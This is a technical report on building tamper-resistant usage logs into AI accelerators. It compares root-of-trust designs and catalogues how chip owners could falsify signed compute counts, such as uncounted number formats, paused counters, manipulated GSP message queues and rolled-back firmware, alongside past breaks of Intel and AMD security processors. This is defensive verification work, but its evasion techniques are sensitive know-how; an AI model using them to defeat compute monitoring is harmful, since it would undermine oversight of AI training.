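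Google and the non-profit company lowRISC lead OpenTitan, which has two main versions. Earl Grey is a stand-alone security chip for a circuit board, and Darjeeling is a block for building into larger chips.

AMD's PSP is a small Arm processor inside AMD's CPUs and GPUs. On server CPUs, it runs the firmware for SEV-SNP, AMD's system for confidential virtual machines. On GPUs, including the Instinct accelerators, it checks and loads firmware for the chip's other processors.

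Pluton grew out of the security hardware in Microsoft's Xbox One. Microsoft announced a version for PCs in 2020 with AMD, Intel and Qualcomm, which build it into their processors. Pluton stores keys and helps show that Windows started correctly.

The figures for Caliptra in this table come from CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Hardware Specification*, and those for Darjeeling from an OpenTitan datasheet.

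| | Caliptra 2.1 | OpenTitan | AMD PSP | Pluton |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Processor | 32-bit RISC-V (VeeR EL2) | 32-bit RISC-V (Ibex) | Arm | Dedicated core, few public details |
| Working memory | 256 KB for code, 256 KB for data | Darjeeling: 64 KB, plus 1 MB shared with the larger chip | Varies by chip | Few public details |
| Boot ROM | 96 KB | Darjeeling: 32 KB and 64 KB | On the chip | Few public details |
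| Key storage | Encrypted secret in fuses, and a vault that software cannot read | Key manager that supports DICE | Secrets unique to each chip | Hardware that hides keys even from Pluton's firmware |
| Cryptography | Hashing, encryption, ordinary and quantum-resistant signatures | Hashing, encryption, signatures | Cryptographic coprocessor | Functions of a standard PC security chip (TPM 2.0) |
| Updates | Signed by the chipmaker and the owner | Owner can add a second signature | Signed by AMD | Signed by Microsoft, often through Windows Update |
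| Openness | Open circuits and firmware | Open circuits and firmware | Proprietary, though AMD has published its SEV firmware | Proprietary |

Pluton and AMD's PSP are both widely used, but Pluton is found mainly in Windows PCs. Google announced in early 2025 that OpenTitan chips had entered production and would be used first in Chromebooks.

It is harder to establish which AI accelerators contain Caliptra. After the 2022 launch, SemiAnalysis predicted in *Caliptra* that Microsoft and Google would require a Caliptra-based root of trust in all the compute, networking and storage-controller chips they bought for their data centres. Neither that forecast nor NVIDIA's membership of the project shows that any particular GPU contains the block. A slide presentation, CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025), dates version 2.1 of the design to September 2025. If chip designs take one to four years to change,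 as Petrie and Aarne estimate, accelerators with that version would appear between late 2026 and late 2029. A verifier can check the name on a chip's identity certificate for the word "Caliptra", which the specification's template includes. However, the chipmaker signs that certificate, so the verifier has to trust the chipmaker to have used the name accurately.

### What these designs already offer a logger

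A logger needs a signing key that no other firmware can use, and this is where Caliptra is strongest. Its hardware keeps private keys in a vault, and firmware can use them through the hardware but cannot read them. CHIPS Alliance designed the vault assuming that an attacker might control all the replaceable code on the chip, including Caliptra's own. Someone who took over the firmware could therefore sign false entries while they stayed in control, but should not be able to copy the key and continue signing elsewhere. Opening Caliptra's debugging port erases the secrets.

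Caliptra can also create separate keys for other components. Each key's certificate lists the firmware measurements of the component that requested it, and Caliptra stops using the key if those measurements change. Caliptra could therefore sign entries for a logger on another processor, using a separate key that the logger never holds.

Caliptra also has a feature to protect against a manufacturer that has kept a copy of the chip's factory secret. Its fuses include two 16-byte slots for extra random data, which the chip's buyer can add after delivery. The chip mixes this data with the factory secret to produce a new identity key, so a copy of the factory secret is no longer enough to forge signatures. CHIPS Alliance intended this to protect buyers, but inspectors in a verification scheme could also use it by watching the chip fill both slots during installation and then registering the new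 key. If they left a slot empty, the owner could fill it later and change the chip's identity, which the verifier would have to treat as a break in the record.

Caliptra normally runs firmware only if both the chipmaker and the owner have signed it, and a chip can store a hash of the owner's public key in its fuses. An agreement could similarly repurpose this rule by requiring the fuses to hold a hash of the verifier's key instead. The chipmaker could then not release new logging firmware without the verifier's signature. But the owner would lose the control that Caliptra was meant to provide, and a slow or hostile verifier could delay security fixes.

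Caliptra can replace its firmware without restarting the larger chip, so a flawed version could run for ten minutes, alter a stored total and then be replaced by a sound version. Caliptra makes such replacements detectable by keeping one measurement of the current firmware and a cumulative measurement of every version run since the chip was last switched on. A chip that ran versions A, B and C in turn has a different cumulative value from one that went straight from A to C. A verifier who later learned that B was flawed could tell which chips had run it.

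Storage is a weaker point. Caliptra loses all its working data when the power goes off, so it would need outside help to preserve a running total or sequence number. The only counters in its fuses record firmware versions, and the specification guarantees them only 64 steps. If a logger used one for hourly sequence numbers, those steps would last less than three days. Earl Grey is better equipped because it has its own flash memory. Open Se Cura's *Earl Grey Top Level Specification*, an early draft, lists 512 KB.

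Timing would also need care, because Caliptra's timers rely on the larger chip to report their clock speed. If the clock ran at 400 MHz and the chip reported 800 MHz, a program meant to wait one hour would wait two. The count would still be correct for the full two hours, and the verifier's nonces would expose the timing error.

### The mailbox problem

The main difficulty is getting the count into the root of trust. CHIPS Alliance designed Caliptra for control tasks, such as starting the chip or approving firmware, and does not require it to handle the data the chip works on. The standard design does not connect it to the tensor cores.

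Other processors reach Caliptra through a mailbox, a buffer that both sides can use. The sender locks the mailbox, writes a command with its data, and triggers Caliptra's core. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Runtime Firmware v2.0.1* describes the core's main loop, in which it wakes, carries out the command, writes a reply and goes back to sleep. The commands already in this firmware could protect a usage log without any new code:

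1. Every hour, the processor that reads the counters writes a log entry and sends its hash to Caliptra.
2. Caliptra updates one of its 32 protected registers with the formula new value = H(old value ‖ hash of entry), where ‖ means joining the two end to end.
3. When the verifier sends a nonce, Caliptra signs the nonce together with the values of all the registers.
4. The verifier repeats the calculation from the stored entries and compares the result with the signed value.

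Once Caliptra has added an entry to this chain, nobody can edit, remove or reorder it without changing the final value. The chain resets whenever the chip loses power, so the verifier would need to get a signed value before each planned shutdown.

None of this shows that an entry was true when it arrived. Caliptra receives only a 384-bit hash, which doesn't reveal whether the count is true. The bus (the shared wiring that carries data around the chip) identifies which component sent the message, so the chip's designers could accept log entries from only one processor. But that processor and its firmware would remain in the TCB. On an NVIDIA-style chip where GSP-RM supplied the count, adding Caliptra would secure the signature but leave the most complicated part of the logging path unchanged.

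CHIPS Alliance's list of threats includes the surrounding chip sending Caliptra manipulated firmware measurements, but leaves the countermeasure blank. The document is a draft with several unfinished passages, so this may be an oversight. Still, it is hard to see what Caliptra could do about false measurements when it has nothing to compare them against.

OpenTitan's Darjeeling also has mailboxes (an earlier datasheet lists ten) and would have the same problem if another processor supplied the count. A stand-alone Earl Grey chip would be even further from the counters, because it receives only what arrives at its pins. AMD's PSP has wider reach because it loads firmware for the GPU's other processors, but loading a processor's firmware does not in itself give access to that processor's counters. Pluton is inside a PC's main processor, so it has no natural connection to a separate accelerator.

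### Ways around the mailbox

Caliptra's designers have dealt with a version of this problem for firmware. In the original arrangement, called passive mode, the larger chip's own root of trust calculates firmware hashes and sends them to Caliptra. Version 2 added a mode in which Caliptra can fetch firmware from memory over the bus and calculate the hash itself, so it no longer has to accept another processor's hash for that firmware.

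A meter could work the same way if the chipmaker put the meter's register on the bus and let Caliptra read it directly, so that no other processor needed to handle the count. However, chipmakers can add their own address translation around Caliptra, and this determines where a read request goes. Code that controlled the translation could redirect Caliptra's request from the meter to ordinary memory holding a false number. The bus and any firmware that configures it would therefore join the TCB, unless the designers fixed the route in hardware.

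A private wire that carried only the count from the fixed-function meter to the root of trust would be safer, because no firmware on another processor could change the count on the way. The TCB would then consist of the meter, the wire, and the root of trust with its firmware.

The meter would still have to keep its own total. If it instead sent the root of trust a pulse for every 2²⁰ FLOP, as in the register described earlier, an H100 at its FP16 peak would send about 950 million pulses a second. CHIPS Alliance gives Caliptra's performance at 400 MHz, so the pulses would come faster than the core's clock ticks. Connecting the 64-bit register's outputs to the root of trust would be more practical, since it could then read the total once an hour.

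However, a private wire makes the root of trust less standard, because arithmetic units differ between NVIDIA, AMD and Google chips. A mailbox works on all of them, which helps to explain why a shared design would use one. A compromise could be to standardise only the connection. Every chip would give the root of trust the same set of read-only registers, one for each number format, and each manufacturer would design the meter behind them. Inspectors would have to examine that meter separately for each model of chip.

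Where a private wire is impractical, the meter could protect its own readings by calculating an HMAC from the count and a sequence number, using a secret shared with the root of trust. Other processors could then carry the message but could not alter it or pass off an old one as new. This would add hashing circuits and a secret to a meter that could otherwise be very simple, and the two components would still need a safe way to agree on the secret when the chip started.

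### One security core or two?

Even with a private wire, some processor has to run the logging firmware. The simplest arrangement would run it on the root of trust, where the count would go straight to the processor that signs it. Caliptra's core should have enough room, since it has 256 KB of instruction memory and subtracting two readings and formatting an entry takes little code. The firmware would also need a new routine to wake the core on a schedule, because the core now sleeps until another processor sends a command. Without that routine, the larger chip would control when usage is logged.

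But much of the reason to trust Caliptra is that it is small and that many people have examined the same version. Outside auditors have reviewed its circuits, boot ROM and firmware. In one audit, the security company NCC Group (2023) aimed, among other things, to check that the code cleared keys from memory after use and that the defences against fault injection were sound. A manufacturer that added a meter would be running code that those audits did not cover.

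Certification raises a similar problem. CHIPS Alliance describes Caliptra as ready for FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, but a certificate covers only particular versions of a module. New logging code and later fixes to it would probably require further testing. CHIPS Alliance also lets manufacturers use the Caliptra trademark for the full version 2 design only if they leave its main hardware unchanged.

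The meter could instead become part of the standard version, which every company would share. The project's four founding companies sit on its technical committee and decide major questions by a three-quarters vote, so any two of them could block the proposal. All four develop AI models or sell AI chips, and regulators might use the meter to check on them or their customers.

Putting the logging firmware on a second core would leave the root of trust unchanged. Version 2 of Caliptra already provides such a core, the Manufacturer Control Unit (MCU), for chip-specific code. Caliptra loads the MCU's firmware into memory that the MCU cannot yet access, compares the firmware's hash with a signed list, and only then allows the MCU to run it. The MCU can send Caliptra a hash to sign, using a command in CHIPS Alliance's *External Mailbox (MCI Mailbox) Commands Spec*. The signing key can have a certificate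 that identifies the MCU's firmware.

This design again uses a mailbox, but the program on the other side is much smaller than GSP-RM. A logger on a small core might need a few tens of kilobytes. A flaw in the logger could still produce false totals, but it would not give an attacker control of the root of trust. Once the manufacturer fixed the flaw, the verifier could stop accepting entries from the old version.

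The MCU is not an ideal place for the meter, because it also handles firmware updates and other management tasks. Its software uses Tock, a small operating system that keeps applications out of one another's memory, so a fault in the update program should not affect the logger. But Tock would be in the TCB, along with any code that could change the settings of the meter's connection. A core that did only metering would avoid this and take up little space, since even a complete second copy of Caliptra would occupy only about another 0.1% of a chip the size of the H100.

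Chipmakers already combine security processors in this way. Several of AMD's PC processors contain both a PSP and Pluton, and NVIDIA's H100 has the FSP and SEC2. For a new accelerator, the best arrangement is probably a metering core that has a private wire from the meter, plus an unmodified root of trust that signs the core's entries. Running everything on one core makes more sense for a processor designed for verification from the start, because there is no established version to preserve.

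### Why FlexHEG's designers prefer open designs

FlexHEG's guarantee processor is one such design. Ansari reports that Petrie and his colleagues recommend basing it on an open root of trust such as OpenTitan or Caliptra. Petrie and Aarne argue that openness is practical because a separate guarantee processor can be small and need not be especially fast. Its designers could publish everything without exposing the accelerator's trade secrets, which would be much harder if the same functions were spread through an NVIDIA GPU. Rival governments could examine the design before adding it to chips they did not trust, and compare it with scans of finished processors.

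Publishing a design lets people outside the company look for flaws before the chips are in use, though it doesn't guarantee security. With the proprietary processors from AMD and Intel, outsiders have often found weaknesses in products already on sale. Caliptra's specification cites one of these cases, *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, which used voltage faults to attack AMD's PSP, to explain why the block needs physical protection.

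Neither open design could recalculate samples of an accelerator's work at the speed of one SM, which is what Petrie and Aarne would like a guarantee processor to do. An SM on an H100 can do about 7.5 × 10¹² FP16 operations per second. Caliptra's core completes at most one instruction per clock cycle, or 4 × 10⁸ per second at 400 MHz, and has no floating-point instructions. Even if each instruction could do a floating-point operation, the core would be nearly 19,000 times too slow. A guarantee processor based on Caliptra could therefore hold the keys and sign the log, but would need separate arithmetic circuits to recalculate results.

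Petrie and Aarne also suggest installing guarantee processors from several manufacturers, giving them the same instructions and comparing the results. With three processors, the system could accept any result that two of them shared, so a backdoor in one would not be enough to falsify a log. They warn that this arrangement might make it easier for a single compromised processor to sabotage the chip. For a usage log, the three processors would also need separate connections to the meter, or preferably separate meters, because a false count sent through one shared mailbox would reach all three and their results would still match.

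## How can a correctly signed log contain false values, and what prevents it?

A false count that reaches the signing key gets a valid signature, however well the chip guards the key. Cameras and lorries that sign their own records have already signed false ones without anyone stealing a key.

### Genuine signatures on false records

In August 2025, Nikon released firmware that let its Z6III camera sign photographs. The signatures follow C2PA, an industry standard for recording an image's origin and edits. Nikon aimed the service mainly at media organisations and others whose work must be highly trustworthy.

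About a week later, Nikon confirmed a flaw that the photographer Adam Horshack had found. The camera's multiple-exposure mode, which combines several pictures into one, would sign an image from a camera that had no signing certificate. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that Horshack then used a second Z6III to get a valid signature on an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane, without extracting the key. The signature correctly identified the camera, but no check had established that the picture came from that camera's sensor. Nikon suspended the service, which was still disabled in August 2026, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026).

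Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* adds a second kind of evidence by using depth information to check that the subject was three-dimensional. This should catch a photograph of a screen. It would catch image data inserted inside the camera only if the depth information came by a route that the attacker could not also falsify.

Tachographs are a closer parallel to a usage log, because the law requires them and the people they monitor have physical access to them. A tachograph records when a lorry driver drives and rests. In the EU's digital version, a motion sensor near the gearbox sends pulses to a recording unit, and inspectors download digitally signed records. A magnet on the sensor can disrupt the pulses, so the unit records rest while the lorry is moving. According to the trade magazine Commercial Motor, magistrates in Rochdale, England, fined a driver £200 for this in October 2009.

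The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 1266/2009* (2009) responded with three technical requirements, which applied from October 2012:

- The recording unit must compare the motion sensor with at least one independent source of information about movement.
- It must record a conflict if the sensor shows zero speed for more than a minute while another source shows movement.
- The sensor must either detect a disruptive magnetic field or be immune to it.

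The regulation did not require owners to replace working tachographs, and a later regulation superseded it in 2014. The fraud has continued. trans.info's *Lorry ‘rested’ while driving* describes a Spanish case in which officers saw a lorry moving and then found that its tachograph had recorded rest. A test centre confirmed that the false record stopped when technicians removed the magnet. Newpost.gr's *Συνελήφθη οδηγός φορτηγού στην Ελευσίνα για επέμβαση στον ταχογράφο* (2026) reported that in November 2026 Greek authorities arrested a driver in Elefsina over another magnet.

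These cases show that a simple attack on the input can remain in use many years after a technical fix is introduced. They do not prove that the independent source failed, since the lorries may have had older tachographs. In the Spanish case, the first evidence came from officers who had watched the road.

### Event signal

The meter on an AI chip does not count work that produces no pulse. The owner needs only software, not special access, to run work on circuits, or in a number format, that the meter does not cover.

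Some of these gaps would be hard to exploit. An H100's general arithmetic units reach about 7% of its FP16 tensor peak, so hiding a training run on them would take roughly 14 times as many chips. A missing number format is much more dangerous. If the meter counted FP16 but not FP8, hidden work could run twice as fast as counted work. Software can also build floating-point multiplications from several integer ones, so a meter should cover integer tensor operations too.

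The defence is to count every arithmetic unit and format, and to add a second count from a different point in the circuit. One candidate is the number of cycles the tensor cores are busy, which on NVIDIA's chips does not depend on the format. The two counts should not share a signal, because a gap in that signal would make both miss the same work.

The chip could use the second count in a check modeled on the tachograph rules, recording a conflict whenever one count stood still for a minute while the other rose. An owner could avoid triggering this check by keeping a small amount of counted work running. The European Commission anticipated a similar trick and also allowed tachographs to record a conflict when two speeds differ significantly for more than a minute. A chip could similarly check whether the ratio of its two counts is within the range possible for its hardware.

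### Counter register

Outside confidential mode, an administrator of the host can pause, clear or reassign an H100's counters. Pausing a counter for 54 minutes of every hour would reduce the recorded total for a steady workload to a tenth of its true value. Reassigning the counter to a rarer event could reduce the total almost to zero.

To prevent this, trusted firmware could configure the counter at start-up and then set a lock that only a chip reset can open. Each log entry would include the counter's settings, the number of attempts to change them, and the number of resets, because each reset briefly opens the lock.

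For rare events, such as unlocking the chip's debugging features, O'Gara and colleagues suggest a counter made of fuses that the chip burns one at a time. Software cannot restore a burnt fuse, so the count can only rise. This method would not work for counting FLOP because the chip would run out of fuses immediately.

O'Gara and colleagues also warn that an attacker could cut the power while the chip is saving a counter's value. The stored value might then be out of date or incomplete. A chip could keep two copies and overwrite only the older one, so that a complete copy always survives. Faults that an owner induces in the circuits are harder to prevent, because they can affect the lock as well as the counter.

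### Read path

Gu and colleagues' 2026 MLSys paper provides the best evidence of weaknesses in a read path. They examined the channel between NVIDIA's driver and the GSP on an H100 in confidential mode. Messages in both directions wait in queues in shared system memory, which a malicious host can read and change. The researchers intercepted the commands, identified them with a list of 1,588 command types, and inspected the shared memory from the host's side.

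Encryption protects the contents of each message but not the headers, which include the pointers to the next message to read. A host could reorder, repeat or drop messages by changing those pointers. Each header also gives the number of blocks the message occupies, which can identify the type of command with high accuracy when there is more than one block. A host might therefore be able to drop only the messages that a logger needed.

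The researchers saw the exposed headers but inferred the manipulation from them, and they write only that it "may partially undermine" the integrity of execution. The headers contain sequence numbers, which would prevent the attack if the GSP rejected out-of-order messages, but outsiders cannot easily check whether it does because the firmware is closed. A logger on the GSP might also avoid the channel by taking its own readings. Still, encrypting a counter reading does not guarantee that it will arrive, or arrive only once.

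Gu and colleagues found that the signals indicating when SEC2 has finished a task, such as wiping memory, are also unprotected, so the host could alter them. A logger that relied on such a signal might copy an old reading before the new one was ready.

The H100 protects bulk data better. Its copy engines use a different number in encrypting each transfer, so an old message fails the receiver's check if the host resends it. Gu and colleagues explain that much of NVIDIA's software predates confidential computing and that the company has to update each part separately. They reported their findings to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the headers too.

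A private wire from the meter to the signing processor would avoid shared memory. If the meter protects its readings with an HMAC instead, the HMAC should cover the counter's identity as well as the count and sequence number. Otherwise, an attacker could substitute a genuine reading from a counter that rises more slowly.

The meter should also send its running total instead of the amount since the last reading. Suppose the totals at 13:00, 14:00 and 15:00 are 500.00, 501.44 and 502.88, in units of 10¹⁸ FLOP. If the host blocks the 14:00 reading, the next entry covers two hours and includes all 2.88 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. If the meter had sent hourly amounts, 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP would have been missing from the log.

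### Logging firmware

Logging firmware can record a false value by converting the count wrongly, skipping an interval or changing a value before requesting the signature. A programming mistake can cause this without an attacker. In the sample hour, the count rises by about 3.5 × 10¹⁴ instructions. If a programmer stored that increase in a 32-bit variable, it would keep only the remainder after division by 2³², which is less than 4.3 billion. At 4,096 FLOP per instruction, the entry would show less than 1.8 × 10¹³ FLOP, or about 0.001% of the real total. If reviewers missed the mistake and approved the firmware, every chip running it would still pass attestation.

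A manufacturer could also introduce such an error deliberately, or an attacker could exploit a flaw to change values in the firmware's memory. The usual defence is to keep the code small and isolate it from everything else on the chip.

If the entry contains raw counter readings, a simple rule also exposes skipped intervals. The reading at the start of each entry must equal the reading at the end of the previous one:

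start reading of entry *n* + 1 = end reading of entry *n*

If entry 2,117 ended at 501.44 and entry 2,118 began at 501.90, then 0.46 × 10¹⁸ FLOP would be missing. Firmware controlled by an attacker could invent readings that left no such gap. To prevent that, the signing processor could check the meter's HMAC itself before signing. Compromised logging firmware could then withhold a reading but not change it.

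### Signing interface

The wrong program might also be able to use the signing key. If a security processor signs any hash submitted by the software-update firmware, an attacker who controlled that firmware could write a log entry with any total, submit its hash and receive a valid signature. The security processor could not detect the forgery because a hash does not reveal what it represents. Similarly, the signing function in Nikon's camera accepted the output of a mode that could include image data from elsewhere.

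The log therefore needs a key that the chip reserves for the logger, which Caliptra could already provide. The signing processor should also build part of the message itself:

signature = Sign(log key, H("usage log" ‖ sequence number ‖ meter total ‖ other fields))

The fixed label prevents a signature made for another purpose from passing as a log entry. The signing processor would supply the sequence number and read the total from the meter. A program could then ask the processor to sign the current total but could not propose a different one.

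### Export

Sequence numbers and nonces expose entries that the owner withholds or reuses. Counting any gap in the log as usage at the chip's peak rate also discourages the owner from withholding entries.

The verifier's software can be a weak point. Nikon responded to the problem by revoking every certificate it had issued between the launch and the suspension. But according to PetaPixel, the tools for checking C2PA signatures did not look for revoked certificates by default, so they accepted Horshack's pictures until they were made to check for revocation. Cameras with a certificate could also keep signing until their owners next connected them to Nikon's cloud service. Similarly, chips in a data centre without an internet connection could keep signing with logging firmware that the verifier no longer accepted. The verifier's software should therefore reject revoked certificates and unapproved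 firmware unless someone explicitly overrides it.

Revocation also invalidated the signatures on genuine photographs. A verifier who rejected every entry from a flawed logger would likewise lose the records of honest owners. A lifetime total kept in hardware would limit the damage, because repaired firmware could read it and recover the total usage for the affected period, if the flaw had not affected the meter.

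### A log that shows a tenth of the work

Suppose a chip performs 10²⁰ FLOP in 250,000 seconds (just under three days), but its log shows only 10¹⁹ FLOP. The chip's actual average rate is 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, the same as in the sample entry.

The signature still verifies because the security processor and the verifier both hash the entry containing 10¹⁹, and neither uses the true figure of 10²⁰. If every chip in a training run under-reported by the same factor of ten, a run of 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP would appear as 9 × 10²⁴, below the EU's threshold.

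Extra fields could expose the false total, but which ones work depends on its cause. The table compares three causes. In the first, the logging firmware divides the total by ten. In the second, someone stops all the performance counters for 90% of the interval. In the third, the chip does 90% of the work in FP8, which the meter does not count. The rest of the work is in FP16, and the chip runs at 1.83 GHz throughout.

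| Added field or rule | Firmware divides by ten | All counters stop for 90% of the time | 90% of the work in uncounted FP8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw instruction count | Exposes it: 2.4 × 10¹⁶ instructions, ten times too many for the logged total | No | No |
| Elapsed clock cycles | No | Exposes it: 4.6 × 10¹³ cycles instead of 4.6 × 10¹⁴ | No |
| Cycles with busy tensor cores | Exposes it: busy 40% of the time instead of 4% | No, both counts fall together | Exposes it: busy 22% of the time instead of 4% |
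| Memory traffic | Suspicious | No, this count also falls | Suspicious |
| Energy, from a separate sensor | Suspicious | Suspicious | Suspicious |
| Maximum rate | No | No | No |

The verifier can use the elapsed cycles only if it knows how much time has passed, which it can establish with two nonces. Because the cycle counter stopped along with the others, its count is too low for that time, which reveals the stoppage. If an attacker stopped only the instruction counter, the elapsed cycles would look normal, but the busy cycles would show that the instruction total was false.

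Memory traffic is harder to interpret. If the real work needs one byte of memory traffic for every 400 FLOP, it moves 2.5 × 10¹⁷ bytes. Dividing the logged FLOP total by this traffic gives only 40 FLOP per byte, which is low for training but could be normal for a chip that generates text. For each new token, such a chip reads every two-byte (16-bit) model weight and uses it for one multiplication and one addition per user. That is about one FLOP per byte for each user served at the same time, so 40 FLOP per byte could mean 40 users.

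Energy readings have a similar problem. If the chip draws 600 watts during the real work and 100 watts when idle, it would consume about 42 kWh over the interval. A chip that did only a tenth of the work would consume about 10 kWh, assuming power above idle rises in proportion to FLOP. The difference would justify an investigation, but heavy memory traffic or other uncounted activity could account for some of it. Power readings taken outside the chip would be harder for corrupt firmware to falsify.

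Checking the entry against the chip's maximum rate does not expose the false total here. An H100 could do at most about 2.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP in FP16 during the interval, and both the true and the false total are below that. The check can catch a false interval, however. If the entry showed 10²⁰ FLOP in 20,000 seconds, the implied rate would be five times the chip's peak.

A smaller lie would be harder to detect, because a verifier who compares estimates has to allow for differences between honest ones, like those Pedersen and colleagues found between busy cycles and developers' own figures. If the verifier tolerated a difference of five percentage points of peak, an owner could report 35% of peak instead of 40% and hide an eighth of the work. A run of 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP could then appear to fall below the EU's threshold. Exact raw counts would leave much less room for such a lie than estimates do.

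All of these checks also depend on the fields reaching the signing key independently. If one compromised program handled every field, it could leave the elapsed cycles alone and divide every other value by ten. The entry would then look like one from a chip that had been idle for most of three days, and no check on the entry alone would detect the change.

### A sound path

Cloud customers wanted proof that a GPU was genuine and running approved firmware, so manufacturers built identity keys and attestation. There has been much less demand for a count that the chip's owner cannot change. Monfared and colleagues found that the H100 lacks one. No current AI chip is known to provide the first four parts of this specification.

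| Part | Requirement | Closest existing feature |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Meter | Fixed counts for every arithmetic unit and number format, with a second count from a separate point in the circuit | Configurable performance counters |
| 2. Total | A lifetime total that software cannot lower and that survives a power cut | None known for FLOP |
| 3. Settings | A lock on the meter's settings from start-up until reset, with every reset and attempted change in the log | BlueField-3's flags for debugging, which do not cover usage counters |
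| 4. Read path | A private wire, or readings with an HMAC, sequence number and counter identity | The H100's protection against repeated messages in bulk data transfers |
| 5. Logging firmware | A small, isolated program that reports raw readings | NVIDIA's separation kernel or Caliptra's MCU could isolate one, but neither comes with a usage logger |
| 6. Signing | A key that only the logger can use, and a signing processor that reads the total itself | Caliptra can restrict the key but has no standard connection to a meter |
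| 7. Export | Nonces, continuous readings and a peak-rate assumption for missing time | Attestation already uses nonces, and the verifier can set the other rules |

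## How often have security processors been broken?

Every design for a usage log depends on a processor that runs only approved code and keeps a key secret. PCs and servers have contained such processors for more than a decade, and researchers have broken several of the most common ones. Most published cases involve two products, Intel's Management Engine and AMD's Platform Security Processor (PSP). Both check firmware, protect keys and sign attestation reports. A usage logger would rely on the same functions, although neither product kept a log of AI computation.

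### Flaws in firmware

The Management Engine is a small computer with its own operating system inside Intel's chipsets, the chips that connect a CPU to the rest of the machine. In 2017 Mark Ermolov and Maxim Goryachy, of the security company Positive Technologies, found that part of the engine's firmware could write more data than would fit in the space set aside for it. An attacker could use this bug to run unsigned code on the engine, out of reach of ordinary security software. According to Positive Technologies (2017), the attacker needed either physical access to the machine or the credentials for managing it remotely.

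Intel reviewed the rest of the firmware and found further flaws. Intel (2017) lists affected products from eight generations of Core processors and several server lines. It warns that an attacker could impersonate the engine and so undermine its attestation. Intel released new firmware for the versions it still supported and software to renew the machines' keys.

An owner could undo the repair by reinstalling an old, flawed version of the firmware. Positive Technologies pointed out that anyone able to write to the engine's storage could do this, and Intel later confirmed that physical access might make it possible. Anti-rollback hardware prevents this by making a chip refuse outdated firmware. In a white paper about a later flaw, Intel (2020) lists eight chip families, of which only four supported anti-rollback, and the chipset for Intel's Purley servers was not one of them.

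In March 2018, the security company CTS Labs published flaws in the firmware of AMD's PSP after giving AMD less than a day's notice. Trail of Bits' *"AMD Flaws" Technical Summary* (2018) confirmed that CTS Labs' demonstrations worked. According to MSPoweruser's *AMD responds to security vulnerabilities reported by CTS Labs Research*, one flaw let an attacker corrupt the firmware in flash memory without the PSP's checks detecting it, and the change survived a restart.

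AMD promised patches within weeks. Its statement, reproduced in *AMD Confirms CTS-Labs Exploits* (Cutress, 2018), stressed that every attack required administrator access, which already gives an intruder control of the machine. That would reassure a company worried about intruders, but not a verifier, because a chip's owner has administrator access from the start.

A year later, *Insecure Until Proven Updated* (Buhren, Werling and Seifert, 2019) showed how flaws in the PSP's firmware could expose its keys. AMD's server CPUs derive an endorsement key from secrets in their fuses, and AMD certifies the key. Cloud customers rely on it to confirm that a machine encrypts their virtual machines. Buhren and colleagues extracted such keys from first-generation Epyc CPUs. To prove this without publishing the keys, they used them to sign the title of their paper, and anyone can check the signature against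 AMD's certificates.

AMD had already fixed the flaws, but these CPUs accepted any firmware version that AMD had ever signed, so an owner could reinstall a flawed version and extract the key. A dishonest cloud company could use a key from one machine to deceive customers on another machine whose firmware had no flaw.

Newer AMD products have had problems too. MiTAC Computing, a server manufacturer, describes a 2025 flaw that researchers at ETH Zurich found. It let a malicious host interfere while AMD's security processor was setting up the table that protects virtual machines' memory. AMD released fixes.

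### Flaws in the boot ROM

A manufacturer can replace faulty firmware but not a faulty boot ROM. In April 2018, the researcher Kate Temkin disclosed a flaw in the boot ROM of NVIDIA's Tegra X1, a mobile chip used in the Nintendo Switch and other devices. The ROM did not properly limit the length of data arriving over USB in recovery mode, so an attacker could take control before the chip's access restrictions took effect. The Register's *I got 99 secure devices but a Nintendo Switch ain't one* (2018) reports that the attack needed physical access while the device was starting and exposed secrets in the chip's fuses. NVIDIA could make small corrections to the ROM in the factory but not afterwards.

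Manufacturers could still work around the flaw in some products. Cisco (2018) released software that permanently disabled the recovery mode on its Tegra X1 devices. The software protects a device from strangers, but an owner who wanted to falsify a log would have no reason to install it, and it would not make an already copied key secret again.

In May 2019, Intel disclosed a boot ROM flaw in its Converged Security and Management Engine (CSME), the later name for the Management Engine. According to SecurityWeek, an Intel partner reported the flaw first, and Positive Technologies later found it independently. A hardware filter is meant to stop other components from writing to the engine's memory, but it stayed off for several hundred microseconds after each reset, until the boot ROM turned it on. An attacker who controlled a suitable component, such as the processor for a laptop's sensors,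 could use that gap to take over the ROM and reach the chip's master key.

Intel's white paper lists the possible consequences for ten functions of the engine. For Node Manager, which manages servers' power and reports on it, the list includes "Telemetry data are not trusted". The same would be true of a usage log on that processor.

Intel and Positive Technologies disagreed about how serious the flaw was. Positive Technologies' *Unfixable vulnerability in Intel chipsets threatens users and content rightsholders* argues that no firmware update can fix it and that nobody can detect the theft of a key. Intel replied that its updates blocked the known attacks on correctly configured machines, and in April 2020 it knew of no real-world use of the flaw. Both positions can be true, because an update can block the routes to a mistake in the ROM but can't remove the mistake or make a stolen key secret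 again. Newer Intel chips have the filter on from the moment they start.

The white paper also says that Intel encrypts the keys in the fuses with a hardware key that a whole chip family shares. In March 2026, Ermolov announced that he had extracted a different root key from Gemini Lake, a low-power Intel chip for consumer devices. This key protects the data of SGX, Intel's system for isolating programs. The security blog Unmitigated Risk reports that no update can repair the damage because the affected keys are in fuses, but that nobody has shown the same attack on Intel's server chips.

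### A faulty signature check

CPUs contain microcode, low-level instructions that determine how the processor carries out each step of a program. Manufacturers can patch it, and AMD's CPUs should accept only patches signed by AMD. In September 2024, researchers at Google told AMD that someone with administrator access could get past this check on its Zen CPUs.

The signature should cover a hash of the patch, but AMD used a function called CMAC instead of a hash. CMAC requires a secret key, and anyone who knows the key can construct a second input with the same output. All the CPUs that check the same patches need the same key, so an attacker could extract the key for all of them from a single chip.

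*AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025) quotes the researchers' account of finding the key on an old Zen 1 CPU and recognising it as the example key in a US government publication. AMD had used it until at least Zen 4. With the key, the researchers could make their own patch that matched a genuine AMD signature, and could also forge public keys that the CPUs would accept as AMD's.

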